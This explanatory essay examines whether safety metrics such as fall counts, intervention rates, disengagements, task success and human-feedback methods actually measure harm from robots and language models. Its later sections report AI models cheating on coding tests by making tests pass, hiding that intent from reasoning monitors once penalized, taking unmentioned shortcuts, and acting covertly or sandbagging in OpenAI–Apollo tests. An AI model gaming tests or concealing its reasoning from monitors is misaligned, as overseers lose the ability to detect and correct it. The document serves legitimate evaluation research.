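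Two studies using the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, made fast learning on a physical robot look practical. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, used a model-based algorithm that trains on its own predictions. The robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, got an A1 to walk in 20 minutes without a learned model, mainly by implementing existing methods carefully. A separate policy put the robot back on its feet after a fall.

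Neither study gives a total number of falls. Wu and colleagues mark falls on the graph of a single training run and acknowledge that many hours of learning wear a robot out. Smith and colleagues report speed and time. They also describe an early version of the reward, which measured forward speed in the robot's own frame of reference and led the robot to dive onto its head. A quick fall counted as fast forward movement, and readers could not detect these dives from training time alone.

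Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) count falls in *Gait in Eight*. They trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot with CrossQ, an algorithm designed to learn from less data, and compared the results with those from SAC, an older algorithm. The policy either set the joint positions directly or adjusted a built-in stepping rhythm.

| Task | Method | Speed reached | Falls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
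| Forward, office | SAC, direct | 0.013 m/s | 43 | 40 min |
| Forward, office | CrossQ, direct | 0.85 m/s | 15 | 25 min |
| Forward, office | CrossQ, rhythm | 0.3 m/s | 38 | 30 min |
| Forward, outdoors | CrossQ, direct | 0.25 m/s | 19 | 19 min |
| Forward, outdoors | CrossQ, rhythm | 0.33 m/s | 39 | 17 min |
| Any direction, outdoors | CrossQ, direct | none | 6 | 25 min |
| Any direction, outdoors | CrossQ, rhythm | 0.25 m/s forward, 0.15 m/s sideways | 43 | 33 min |

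In the office, the robot using the more efficient algorithm fell about a third as often as the one using SAC and walked far better. This supports the efficiency argument, although the setups also differed in how often they sent commands and how they smoothed them. The outdoor results are less clear. The rhythm controller finished the forward task slightly sooner than direct control but had twice as many falls, and the robot with the fewest falls in the table, six, had learned to stand still.

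The "eight" in the title refers to eight minutes of movement on the forward tasks. The sessions lasted 17 to 40 minutes because people had to reset the robot after falls, turn it around at the edge of the training area and deal with safety stops. Some of the falls were safety stops, because the rhythm controller often pushed the joints to their limits. Bohlinger and colleagues say this caused many unnecessary falls. Fall counts therefore can't be compared unless we know what was counted as a fall.

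Humanoids are less stable than four-legged robots, so they have more to gain from learning quickly. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained two simulated humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, using stiffer joint control and mirrored copies of each robot's experience, so that a step to the left also helps the robot learn to step to the right. The average number of falls dropped from over 2,000 to 440, and 99 percent of the falls in successful runs happened before the robot could walk.

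The results make it possible to see where the reduction comes from. The table includes only versions in which every run learned to walk.

| Robot and version | Minutes until it walks | Falls | Falls per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, full method | 13 | 443 | 34 |
| G1, no mirroring | 21 | 646 | 31 |
| G1, softer joints | 22 | 689 | 31 |
| T1, full method | 13 | 437 | 34 |
| T1, no mirroring | 18 | 583 | 32 |
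| T1, softer joints | 66 | 2,567 | 39 |

The number of falls per minute hardly changes. The full method reduces total falls by shortening the period in which the robot falls, as expected from the efficiency argument. In the first 13 minutes, the robot still falls 440 times, or about once every 1.8 seconds. If someone needed 30 seconds to set a physical humanoid upright after each fall, that would add 3.7 hours of work. The experiments also don't measure how hard the robot lands, so we can't tell from them whether stiffer joints make each fall more damaging.

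*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) includes a fuller record of what broke. The researchers' 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour on hardware, and they repeated this in five 80-minute trials per algorithm. One leg broke during the experiments, possibly because a screw was missing, and took less than 10 minutes to repair. In earlier versions of the robot, leg housings cracked, a hip cover fractured and plastic gears wore down.

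They also cut the number of random movements SAC begins with from the usual 5,000 to 2,000, or about four minutes. This improved efficiency and probably reduced wear on the robot, which performed about as well. SAC was a more capable learner than a simpler algorithm, but it sometimes needed more help. The robot got tangled in its cables more often with SAC, at least partly because it moved around more. A fairer comparison would divide the number of tangles by the distance walked.

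### Safeguards that catch the robot

In Google's work on legged robots, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent falls directly. Their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, divides control between a learner policy, which practices the task, and a recovery policy, which stabilizes the robot.

The learner controls the robot at first. Engineers define a "safety trigger set" of states in which the robot is close to falling but can still recover, for example because its body is low or tilted too far. When the robot enters one of these states, the recovery policy takes over and spreads the robot's feet. A simplified model of the robot's motion then predicts the states that would follow if the learner resumed control. The learner gets control back only if all of those states are safe.

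Across four simulated tasks, the method led to 48.6 percent fewer falls on average than the methods it was compared with, and earned similar or better rewards. The hardware results cover three tasks. The robot did not fall while learning an energy-saving gait, which took 45 minutes of data collection, or while learning to walk with its feet close together, which took a little under half an hour. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, which took 28 minutes of data collection and 115 minutes of total hardware time.

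The recovery policy contributed to this record along with the learner. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, reports how often the recovery policy stepped in. On the energy-saving gait, its share fell from 20 percent to almost zero, which suggests that the learner had become safer. On two-leg balance, its share fell only from 82.5 to 67.5 percent, so the robot still relied heavily on the recovery policy.

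The choice of trigger also matters. With a loose trigger set, the recovery policy started too late to get the feet into position. An older method predicted falls too readily and interrupted so often that learning slowed.

Protection can also come from equipment. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, hung a 3.4-kilogram humanoid from a robot arm by elastic ropes. The arm followed the humanoid's movements, detected failures, lifted it for the next attempt and gradually reduced its support. Twenty minutes of physical training doubled the walking speed of a policy that had first learned in simulation. The short training time reduced the humanoid's exposure to falls, but the arm made stumbles harmless and would have done so even if the policy had learned slowly.

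Some falls will happen anyway, but a robot can learn to make them less severe. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a humanoid that braces itself in a triangular posture when a researcher pushes it over. The robot falls just as often, so a count of falls would not show this improvement.

### Falls and worn gears

One kind of damage can also decrease while another increases. Leo, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology, has aluminum gears that last only about five minutes if it learns to walk without a preprogrammed controller to imitate. In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) compared nine ways for Leo to explore, using a simulation because the real robot would have kept breaking.

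They counted falls and estimated gear fatigue separately. A gear wears when the force on it changes direction. If a tooth could survive N reversals of a given strength, each reversal uses up 1/N of its life. Gear fatigue is the sum of these fractions divided by the gear's 45 teeth. The gear should fail when this number reaches 1, so a value of 50 means roughly 50 replacement gears. The table shows five of the nine methods, averaged over 50 runs.

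| Method | How Leo explores | Return | Falls | Gears used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the action that it currently rates best | 1,908 | 1,984 | 68.7 |
| PADA | Keeps each motor command close to the last one | 1,824 | 5,099 | 1.9 |
| PADA-2 | As PADA, with slightly larger changes | 1,930 | 2,962 | 4.9 |
| OU | Adds slowly drifting noise to the best action | 3,501 | 15,919 | 58.3 |
| OU-PADA | Combines drifting noise with small changes | 2,811 | 12,435 | 2.9 |

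OU produced by far the best walker but had eight times as many falls as Greedy. PADA used up 97 percent fewer gears than Greedy but had 2.6 times as many falls as Greedy. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot may have to reverse its motors suddenly to catch its balance, and PADA prevents these sudden reversals.

Which method damages the robot least depends on how much damage each fall does. Compared with Greedy, PADA saves about 67 gears but adds 3,115 falls, so it does less damage overall only if replacing a gear costs more than repairing the damage from about 47 falls. That might be true with aluminum gears and a padded floor, but it probably isn't with steel gears and a fragile camera on the robot's head.

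No method did best on both kinds of damage, and the researchers concluded that reducing both would take a faster learning algorithm, which supports the efficiency argument. But both measures are incomplete. The fatigue estimate leaves out the impact of the heels striking the ground, and after learning with OU, Leo lifted its legs higher and swung them faster just before those impacts.

### What simulation moves to the first day of use

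Moving training into a simulator removes nearly all of its physical exposure. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026), for example, describes a policy that learned to stand up and soften impacts in 4,096 parallel simulations, then ran on a physical humanoid without further training.

The remaining risk is that the simulator differs from the world in some way that matters, and all of that risk comes when the robot starts work. In Bohlinger and colleagues' simulations, the stepping-rhythm controller never fell. On the physical robot, it fell 38 to 43 times per task, largely because it triggered joint limits that had caused no trouble in simulation.

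Simulation can also rank policies incorrectly. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tried ten on the physical robot, chosen to cover a range of simulated speeds. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest policy in simulation came sixth on the robot. If simulation can misrank policies by walking speed, which is easy to measure, its ranking of policies by rare accidents deserves even less trust.

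A policy that learns on hardware reveals some of these problems during training, when the robot is in a laboratory and people expect it to fail. If the policy is trained in simulation, the problems may not appear until customers have the robots, and a maker that installs it on 1,000 robots at once gives them all the same undetected flaws. A trial period on protected hardware, such as the rope-and-arm system of Hu and colleagues, lets the policy first run on a real robot in the laboratory. This takes time, so a company that cites simulation as a safety measure should say how many hours of physical testing come between training and use.

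### Why task success is not a safety measure

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That rate measures how often the robot completed the task, not how safely it worked. A failure could be harmless, such as leaving a part in the bin, or dangerous, such as dropping one on someone's foot. The successes could also include attempts in which the robot packed the part correctly but swung its arm close to a worker's head.

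Even a perfect success rate doesn't answer these questions. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts across eight tasks, such as folding towels and pouring. It also reports that a juicing robot served shoppers for about seven hours without failure. The paper's main measures are success, speed and robustness to disturbances. In most of the tasks, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it ran out of time or someone stopped it for safety, so the rewards alone don't show whether a failed attempt was slow or dangerous.

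The number of attempts also limits what a clean record can prove. If nothing goes wrong in n independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 attempts. A factory robot with that record that performs 5,000 tasks a day could still fail up to 15 times a day. Task success is evidence of safety only if someone also records what happened in each failure and any contact with people during the successes.

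### Fewer interventions by human trainers

Robot arms often learn with a person nearby who takes over when they get stuck. Researchers report the intervention rate, which is the share of steps under human control. A lower rate can sound like greater safety.

Sometimes the intervention rate falls because the robot has become more skilled. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested a new training method on five physical tasks. Compared with an earlier method, it lowered the intervention rate from 47.1 to 32.3 percent, raised success from 58.0 to 82.5 percent and shortened training from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. Multiplying time by rate suggests that people controlled the arm for about 20 minutes instead of 38, which saves a good deal of work. It would also reduce their exposure to the arm if they had to reach into its workspace, but there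 may be little exposure to reduce when people steer with a hand-held controller.

The rate can also fall because a program now makes the corrections a person used to make. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes an automated agent that intervenes during training, and reports 57 percent fewer human interventions and an 8.6 percent increase in success. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), counts only human-controlled steps as interventions and reports separately how long each kind of automated assistance was in control. A person can still override everything, as a separate safety layer. This arrangement is sensible because it saves labor on routine corrections and keeps a person who can stop the arm, but a low intervention rate alone doesn't show whether that person is still there.

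### Disengagements and crashes

The longest public record of human interventions comes from self-driving cars. California has required companies testing them to report disengagements, times when the technology fails or a test driver takes over for safety. News reports have often ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

For 2022, the self-driving car companies Cruise and Waymo reported about one disengagement every 96,000 miles and every 17,000 miles, respectively, which made Cruise more than five times better on this measure. In October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. One crash can't show that Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo, but a disengagement count could not have included this failure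 because the car had no driver to take over.

The number of human interventions also depends on where a company tests and what it tells its drivers. Cars on quiet suburban roads need fewer interventions than cars in a city center. A company can lower the number by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes testing more dangerous.

Crashes per mile are a much closer measure of the harm people care about. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They compared the cars with a human baseline drawn from crash records for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, set off airbags or caused suspected serious injuries. Injury crashes between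 vehicles at intersections were 96 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. An earlier study by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.8 for human drivers.

This is a clear case in which greater competence reduced injuries. The evidence is good because it measures harm directly, over a known distance and against a stated baseline. But 56.7 million miles is too few to measure an effect on deaths. Americans suffered about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, so average driving over that distance would produce fewer than one. The rate per mile also leaves out any growth in total driving.

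### When failures become rare

Until a system is good enough to work alone, its safety depends partly on the person watching it, and a more reliable system gives that person less to do. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and criticized Uber for doing too little about operators' complacency with automation. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

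Controlled experiments show the same tendency. In one, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005, people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

A supervised system can still become safer overall as failures become rarer, even if the supervisor misses a larger share of them. In 1,000 images, the first group would miss 35 targets (500 × 0.07) and the second would miss 3 (10 × 0.30). The second group was about four times as likely to miss each target, but its targets were 50 times rarer. If failures become ten times rarer, the total number missed rises only if the supervisor becomes more than ten times as likely to miss each one. A supervisor who used to miss 5 percent would have to miss more than half.

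A driver who has seen no failure for six months may well be that inattentive, but we can't learn this from an experiment with images. The error also grows if a safety case assumes that the supervisor is as alert as before. Suppose failures fall from 100 to 10 a year while the supervisor's miss rate rises from 5 to 40 percent. Unnoticed failures then fall from 5 to 4 a year, a reduction of 20 percent. Calculating with the old miss rate would give a reduction of 90 percent. A company that relies on human backup can check this by staging failures at unpredictable times, in a simulator or on a closed track, and measuring how many its supervisors catch.

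## Language models: less human feedback and better supervision

People supervise a language model mostly before its release, by comparing answers it gives during training. Researchers have presented two opposite changes as safety progress: asking people for fewer judgments, and asking them for more detailed ones.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody can write a formula for goals such as a clean table or a helpful answer. Agents also often need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for a person to score directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge a small sample of the agent's behavior and trained a reward model to predict how they would judge the rest.

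The method runs three processes at once. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward. A program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

To compare two clips, the method adds up the predicted rewards in each. If the totals are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is:

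1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two options have equal total rewards, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50 percent. If one option leads by 1, its chance is 73 percent, and if it leads by 3, its chance is 95 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as likely as possible under these predictions.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons between pairs of clips, about 35 minutes of movement in total, nearly matched agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent did better at a driving game than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. People judged less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions. For an Atari game, the labeling would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing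 cost about $25.

The experiments showed that people can convey a goal with little feedback. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues argued that communicating our real objectives to AI systems would help address the concern that they will pursue the wrong ones. This could plausibly improve safety, because a hand-written reward can go wrong in ways that a person watching would notice. But the experiments measured how well agents did their tasks, not whether they caused harm. They also could not test truthfulness, because the agents made no statements.

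One of their tests does bear on safety. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to very long rallies. The problem was that the labels came before the agent had found the behavior that needed correcting, not that there were too few of them. A developer who cites a small number of labels should therefore also say when people gave them.

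### What InstructGPT improved

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model trained on these rankings then scored the model's answers to 31,000 prompts during further training, which used no new human labels.

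In this last stage, the reward for an answer is the reward model's score minus a penalty, β × log(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the current model gives that answer, p₀ is the probability that the model trained only on the sample answers would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward odd answers that the reward model overrates because no contractor ever ranked anything like them.

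The study's best-known result, the preference for a small InstructGPT over the full-sized GPT-3, compares models of very different sizes. Comparing models of the same size better isolates the effect of the training. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Part of the improvement was therefore ability that GPT-3 already had and that a good prompt could bring out.

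The preference figures don't separate instruction-following, truthfulness and harm, but the study's other measurements do.

| What the researchers measured | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | Attempted the right task and kept to stated limits more often |
| Made-up facts in tasks based on a given text | 21 percent, down from 41 percent |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | About twice as often |
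| Toxic text when told to be respectful | About 25 percent less |
| Toxic text with no such instruction | About the same |
| Toxic text when told to be toxic | Much more |
| Bias on two tests of stereotypes | No improvement |

Better instruction-following probably explains all three toxicity results. A model that follows instructions better will be more polite when asked to be polite and more toxic when asked for abuse. Ouyang and colleagues write that this tendency to follow instructions is perhaps the models' greatest limitation. They prioritized helpfulness in training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but told contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

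The effect on total harm depends on who uses the model. Suppose GPT-3 produces 400 toxic passages a month in products that tell it to be respectful, and 100 for users who want abuse. If the new model produces 25 percent fewer in the first group and twice as many in the second, the counts become 300 and 200, and the total is still 500.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to measure harm more directly, by asking contractors whether each answer was potentially harmful. They stopped because the contractors had to guess too much about how people would use the answers. The contractors instead checked for specific problems, such as violent content or harmful advice, but these came up too rarely to show a significant difference between models.

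The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, and it made the model more useful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size did. Whatever its effect on safety, this is a large capability gain for so little computation, and some critics argue that it sped up the whole field.

### Replacing human labels with AI judgments

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reduced human input further in *Constitutional AI*. They trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful answers. People wrote 16 short principles, and a language model applied them.

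The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people or a model wrote to provoke harmful answers. It then criticizes and rewrites its answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this new model gives two answers to each prompt, and a separate model judges which one better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these AI judgments and from human judgments of helpfulness, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

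Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the finished models on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI judgments were less harmful than those trained with human labels. Separate scores make this better evidence than a single preference figure would be. Measuring harmfulness separately also shows why human feedback does not guarantee safety. A model trained only on human judgments of helpfulness became more harmful during training, as scored on a different scale from 0 to 4.

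But the comparison between AI and human labels was uneven. The human labels came from an earlier project in which workers chose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that." In the new tests, workers were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The model trained on human labels had therefore learned one standard and was judged by another, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that AI labels with the new principles did better than the old human labels, but not whether they would do better than human labels collected under the new instructions.

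The method does save human labor. Changing the training goal means editing a principle instead of collecting thousands of new labels. In the second stage, the AI model made 182,831 judgments about harmlessness. At one minute each, people would have spent about 3,000 hours reading answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful responses.

Reading such material can hurt people. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labeled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. Sparing workers this material is a safety gain for them even if the finished model behaves no better. The gain is partial, because people still wrote more than 42,000 of the provocative prompts for Constitutional AI, and crowdworkers tried out the finished models.

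Bai and colleagues also argue that a short list of principles makes the goals of training easier to inspect, because nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. However, they chose their 16 principles ad hoc for research, and they warn that handing more supervision to AI could obscure how decisions are made.

Removing human labels removes a check whose mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmful answers, and an AI judge misses 100 of them. A second copy of that judge would probably miss the same 100. A person who misses 30 percent of harmful answers is a worse judge, but would catch about 70 of those 100 if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Replacing people with a more accurate AI judge can therefore leave more harmful answers undetected than using both.

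Using human judges also reveals where people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, which showed the researchers that many answers had no single correct ranking. An AI judge can give a consistent answer even to a question that divides people.

Constitutional AI kept people in the final evaluation, and reading the answers showed that overtrained models became too harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their replies to provocative prompts. The reward model had evidently given such replies high scores. A company that uses AI judges both to train and to test a model may miss faults like these, so a claim about using fewer human labels should also state how many answers people still read.

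### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's best-known study of reasoning supervision, compared two ways to train a reward model for mathematics. Outcome supervision labels a whole solution as right or wrong based on its final answer, while process supervision labels each step, which required more human work.

The difference matters because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Outcome supervision rewards this, since it checks only the final answer. It also gives less information about failures, because the reward model has to infer where an incorrect solution went wrong.

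For process supervision, people read solutions from a model based on GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. A solution with ten steps at 98 percent each scores 0.82, but if one of those steps falls to 10 percent, the score drops to 0.08.

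Lightman and colleagues then had the GPT-4-based model write many solutions to each test problem and let a reward model pick one. The reward model trained with process supervision picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 problems from MATH, a difficult mathematics benchmark. The reward model trained on outcomes did only slightly better than a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer. Process supervision also did best on recent exam questions that the models could not have seen in training.

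| Exam | Questions | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

These large reward models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a smaller fixed-model comparison of accuracy that changed only the supervision. They used the large process-supervised model in place of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. At every amount of data, process supervision gave higher accuracy than outcome labels, whether those labels were based on the final answer or came from the large model, which could detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

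The improvement took a lot of human labor. A program can check the final answers in MATH, so outcome supervision needed no human labels. Lightman and colleagues reduced the labor by having people label mainly wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. In the small experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" claims that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision and also performs better, and so has a negative alignment tax. It argues that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and makes the reasoning easier to follow, while rewarding outcomes might teach a model to exploit the reward.

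Lightman and colleagues establish the performance half of this claim in mathematics. They argue for the safety half but don't measure harm, deception or reward exploitation. They also trained only the reward models, deliberately leaving out the next step, in which reinforcement learning would push the model that writes the solutions toward higher-scoring reasoning. The model could learn during that step to write reasoning that merely looks good.

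### When a penalty changes the wording

Later experiments tested what happens when training rewards or penalizes a model's written reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied models that cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The models often wrote openly about their plans to cheat, so a monitor model that read the reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized reasoning that the monitor flagged. This stopped some of the cheating, but much of it continued with no sign of the intention in the reasoning.

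*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

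Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Together, these figures show how misleading the first one is. If the solution features track shortcuts exactly, a model that took 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have left 112 of them unmentioned. By the end it would have taken 1,260 and left 459 unmentioned, about four times as many. The number it mentioned would have fallen only 10 percent, from 888 to 801. Someone who counted suspicious words would have reported a 61 percent improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

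In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26 percent rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway if shortcuts earned more reward. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

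Neither case refutes process supervision in mathematics. In a mathematical solution, the written steps are the product, and a reader can check each one. If the derivation is valid, the user still gets a valid solution even if the model reached the answer by a lucky guess. In a programming task, the reasoning only describes what the model is about to do, and the harm comes from the action. Penalizing the reasoning can therefore change what the model writes without changing what it does.

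Process supervision is therefore best justified when a wrong step is itself the harm, or when someone can check the steps against real-world evidence. When developers use the reasoning mainly to detect bad behavior, training on it may make it unreliable for that purpose. They then lose a way to catch the remaining failures, so the expected harm can rise even if the model misbehaves slightly less often.

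Anyone who offers process supervision as a safety method for such tasks needs to count harmful actions without relying on the model's reasoning. In the programming case, that means inspecting the code. They should also report how often the reasoning reveals the harmful actions, both before and after training.

### Comparing one model with and without the method

The general check is to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the safety method and one without, and score them separately for helpfulness, accuracy and harm. Their training should otherwise be the same, including the prompts and amount of computing. If the method replaces human labels with an AI judge's, the people labeling data for the other version should follow the same instructions as the AI judge. The Constitutional AI comparison lacked this control.

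Helpfulness is how well the model does what a user wants, and accuracy is how often its statements or solutions are correct. The harm score should count instances of a specified kind of harm, both in ordinary use and when users try to cause it. InstructGPT's toxicity results would have looked like a clear improvement if the researchers had tested only respectful prompts. People or programs that had no part in the training should do the scoring, since a model can learn what the judge that trained it fails to notice.

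The three scores have to stay separate because a preference score combines them with unknown weights. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But the small model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. Contractors most likely preferred it for following instructions, since truthfulness as measured by that test can't explain their preference.

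In the toxicity test, the model that had only learned to imitate the contractors' sample answers was the least toxic. Contractors also liked it least, possibly because its replies were very short or broken. Choosing a model would therefore have required a trade-off between low toxicity and contractors' preference, which a reader who saw only one of the two scores would not know.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in a range of situations unlike those in its training.

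The method passes the fixed-model part of the check because the same model was tested before and after the training. General capability growth can't explain a drop of that size within one model. The rate also counts the model's actions, so it is better evidence than a count of suspicious words in its reasoning.

The test result does not establish how much safer the model is in use. The model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, itself made covert actions less likely, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. If the rate of covert actions outside tests fell from 13 percent to 3 percent, the gain would still be large, but the model would act covertly more than seven times as often as the test result suggests.

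The covert-action rate is also hard to interpret without the other two scores. A model that abandons difficult tasks has fewer chances to break a rule in secret, so its rate could fall for that reason alone. If the model still completes as many tasks and gets as many right, a lower rate is much more likely to reflect a change in its behavior.

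## Better generalization: whether aims carry over along with skill

No developer can test a system in every situation it will meet, so a system that generalizes well should do less harm in the untested ones. This is true of many systems. A self-driving car trained in Arizona that can also handle snow will crash less often in Minnesota than one that cannot.

However, the argument treats every failure as a lack of skill. A trained system also has a goal, meaning whatever its behavior tends to bring about, and this may differ from the goal its designers intended. It also has restraints, things it has learned not to do. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to take parcels to a loading dock that is always by the north wall, and to slow down near people. Its owner then moves it to a warehouse with the dock on the south side. If its skill doesn't carry over, it bumps into a shelf and stops, which more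 skill would fix. But more skill wouldn't help if only the intended goal fails to carry over and the robot drives every parcel smoothly to the north wall, or if only the restraint fails and the robot reaches the dock but speeds past the staff.

Some alignment researchers expect skills to carry over to new situations better than goals do. A robot that misjudges friction will skid wherever it goes, so experience corrects it, but nothing outside training corrects a robot that skillfully pursues the wrong goal. These researchers often point to evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. Others reply that evolution is a poor analogy for a training process that people can inspect and redirect. Experiments can't settle this for future systems, but they have shown some present systems keeping their skills in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal.

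### Effective robustness

Skill is the easiest of the three to measure, and the best-developed method comes from image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. They objected to the usual practice of treating higher accuracy on a shifted test set (one whose images differ systematically from the training images) as evidence that a method makes a model robust, because models that are more accurate on ordinary images generally do better on shifted ones too, without any special robustness.

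They therefore worked out how much shifted accuracy to expect. They took 78 standard models, none with a robustness technique, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and shifted images. They rescaled each accuracy p as log(p/(1 − p)), fitted a straight line and converted the result back to percentages. The fitted relation, β, gives the expected shifted accuracy for any familiar accuracy. On ImageNetV2, which re-creates the test set of the standard ImageNet benchmark with new photographs, the fit was almost perfect. Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting the expected accuracy:

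effective robustness = acc_shifted − β(acc_familiar)

Suppose an old model gets 76 percent of familiar images right and 64 percent of shifted ones, exactly as β predicts. A new model gets 82 percent and 72 percent. Its accuracy on shifted images is 8 points higher, but β predicts 71 percent for a model with its accuracy on familiar images. Higher accuracy on familiar images therefore explains 7 of the 8 points, and the remaining point is the new model's effective robustness.

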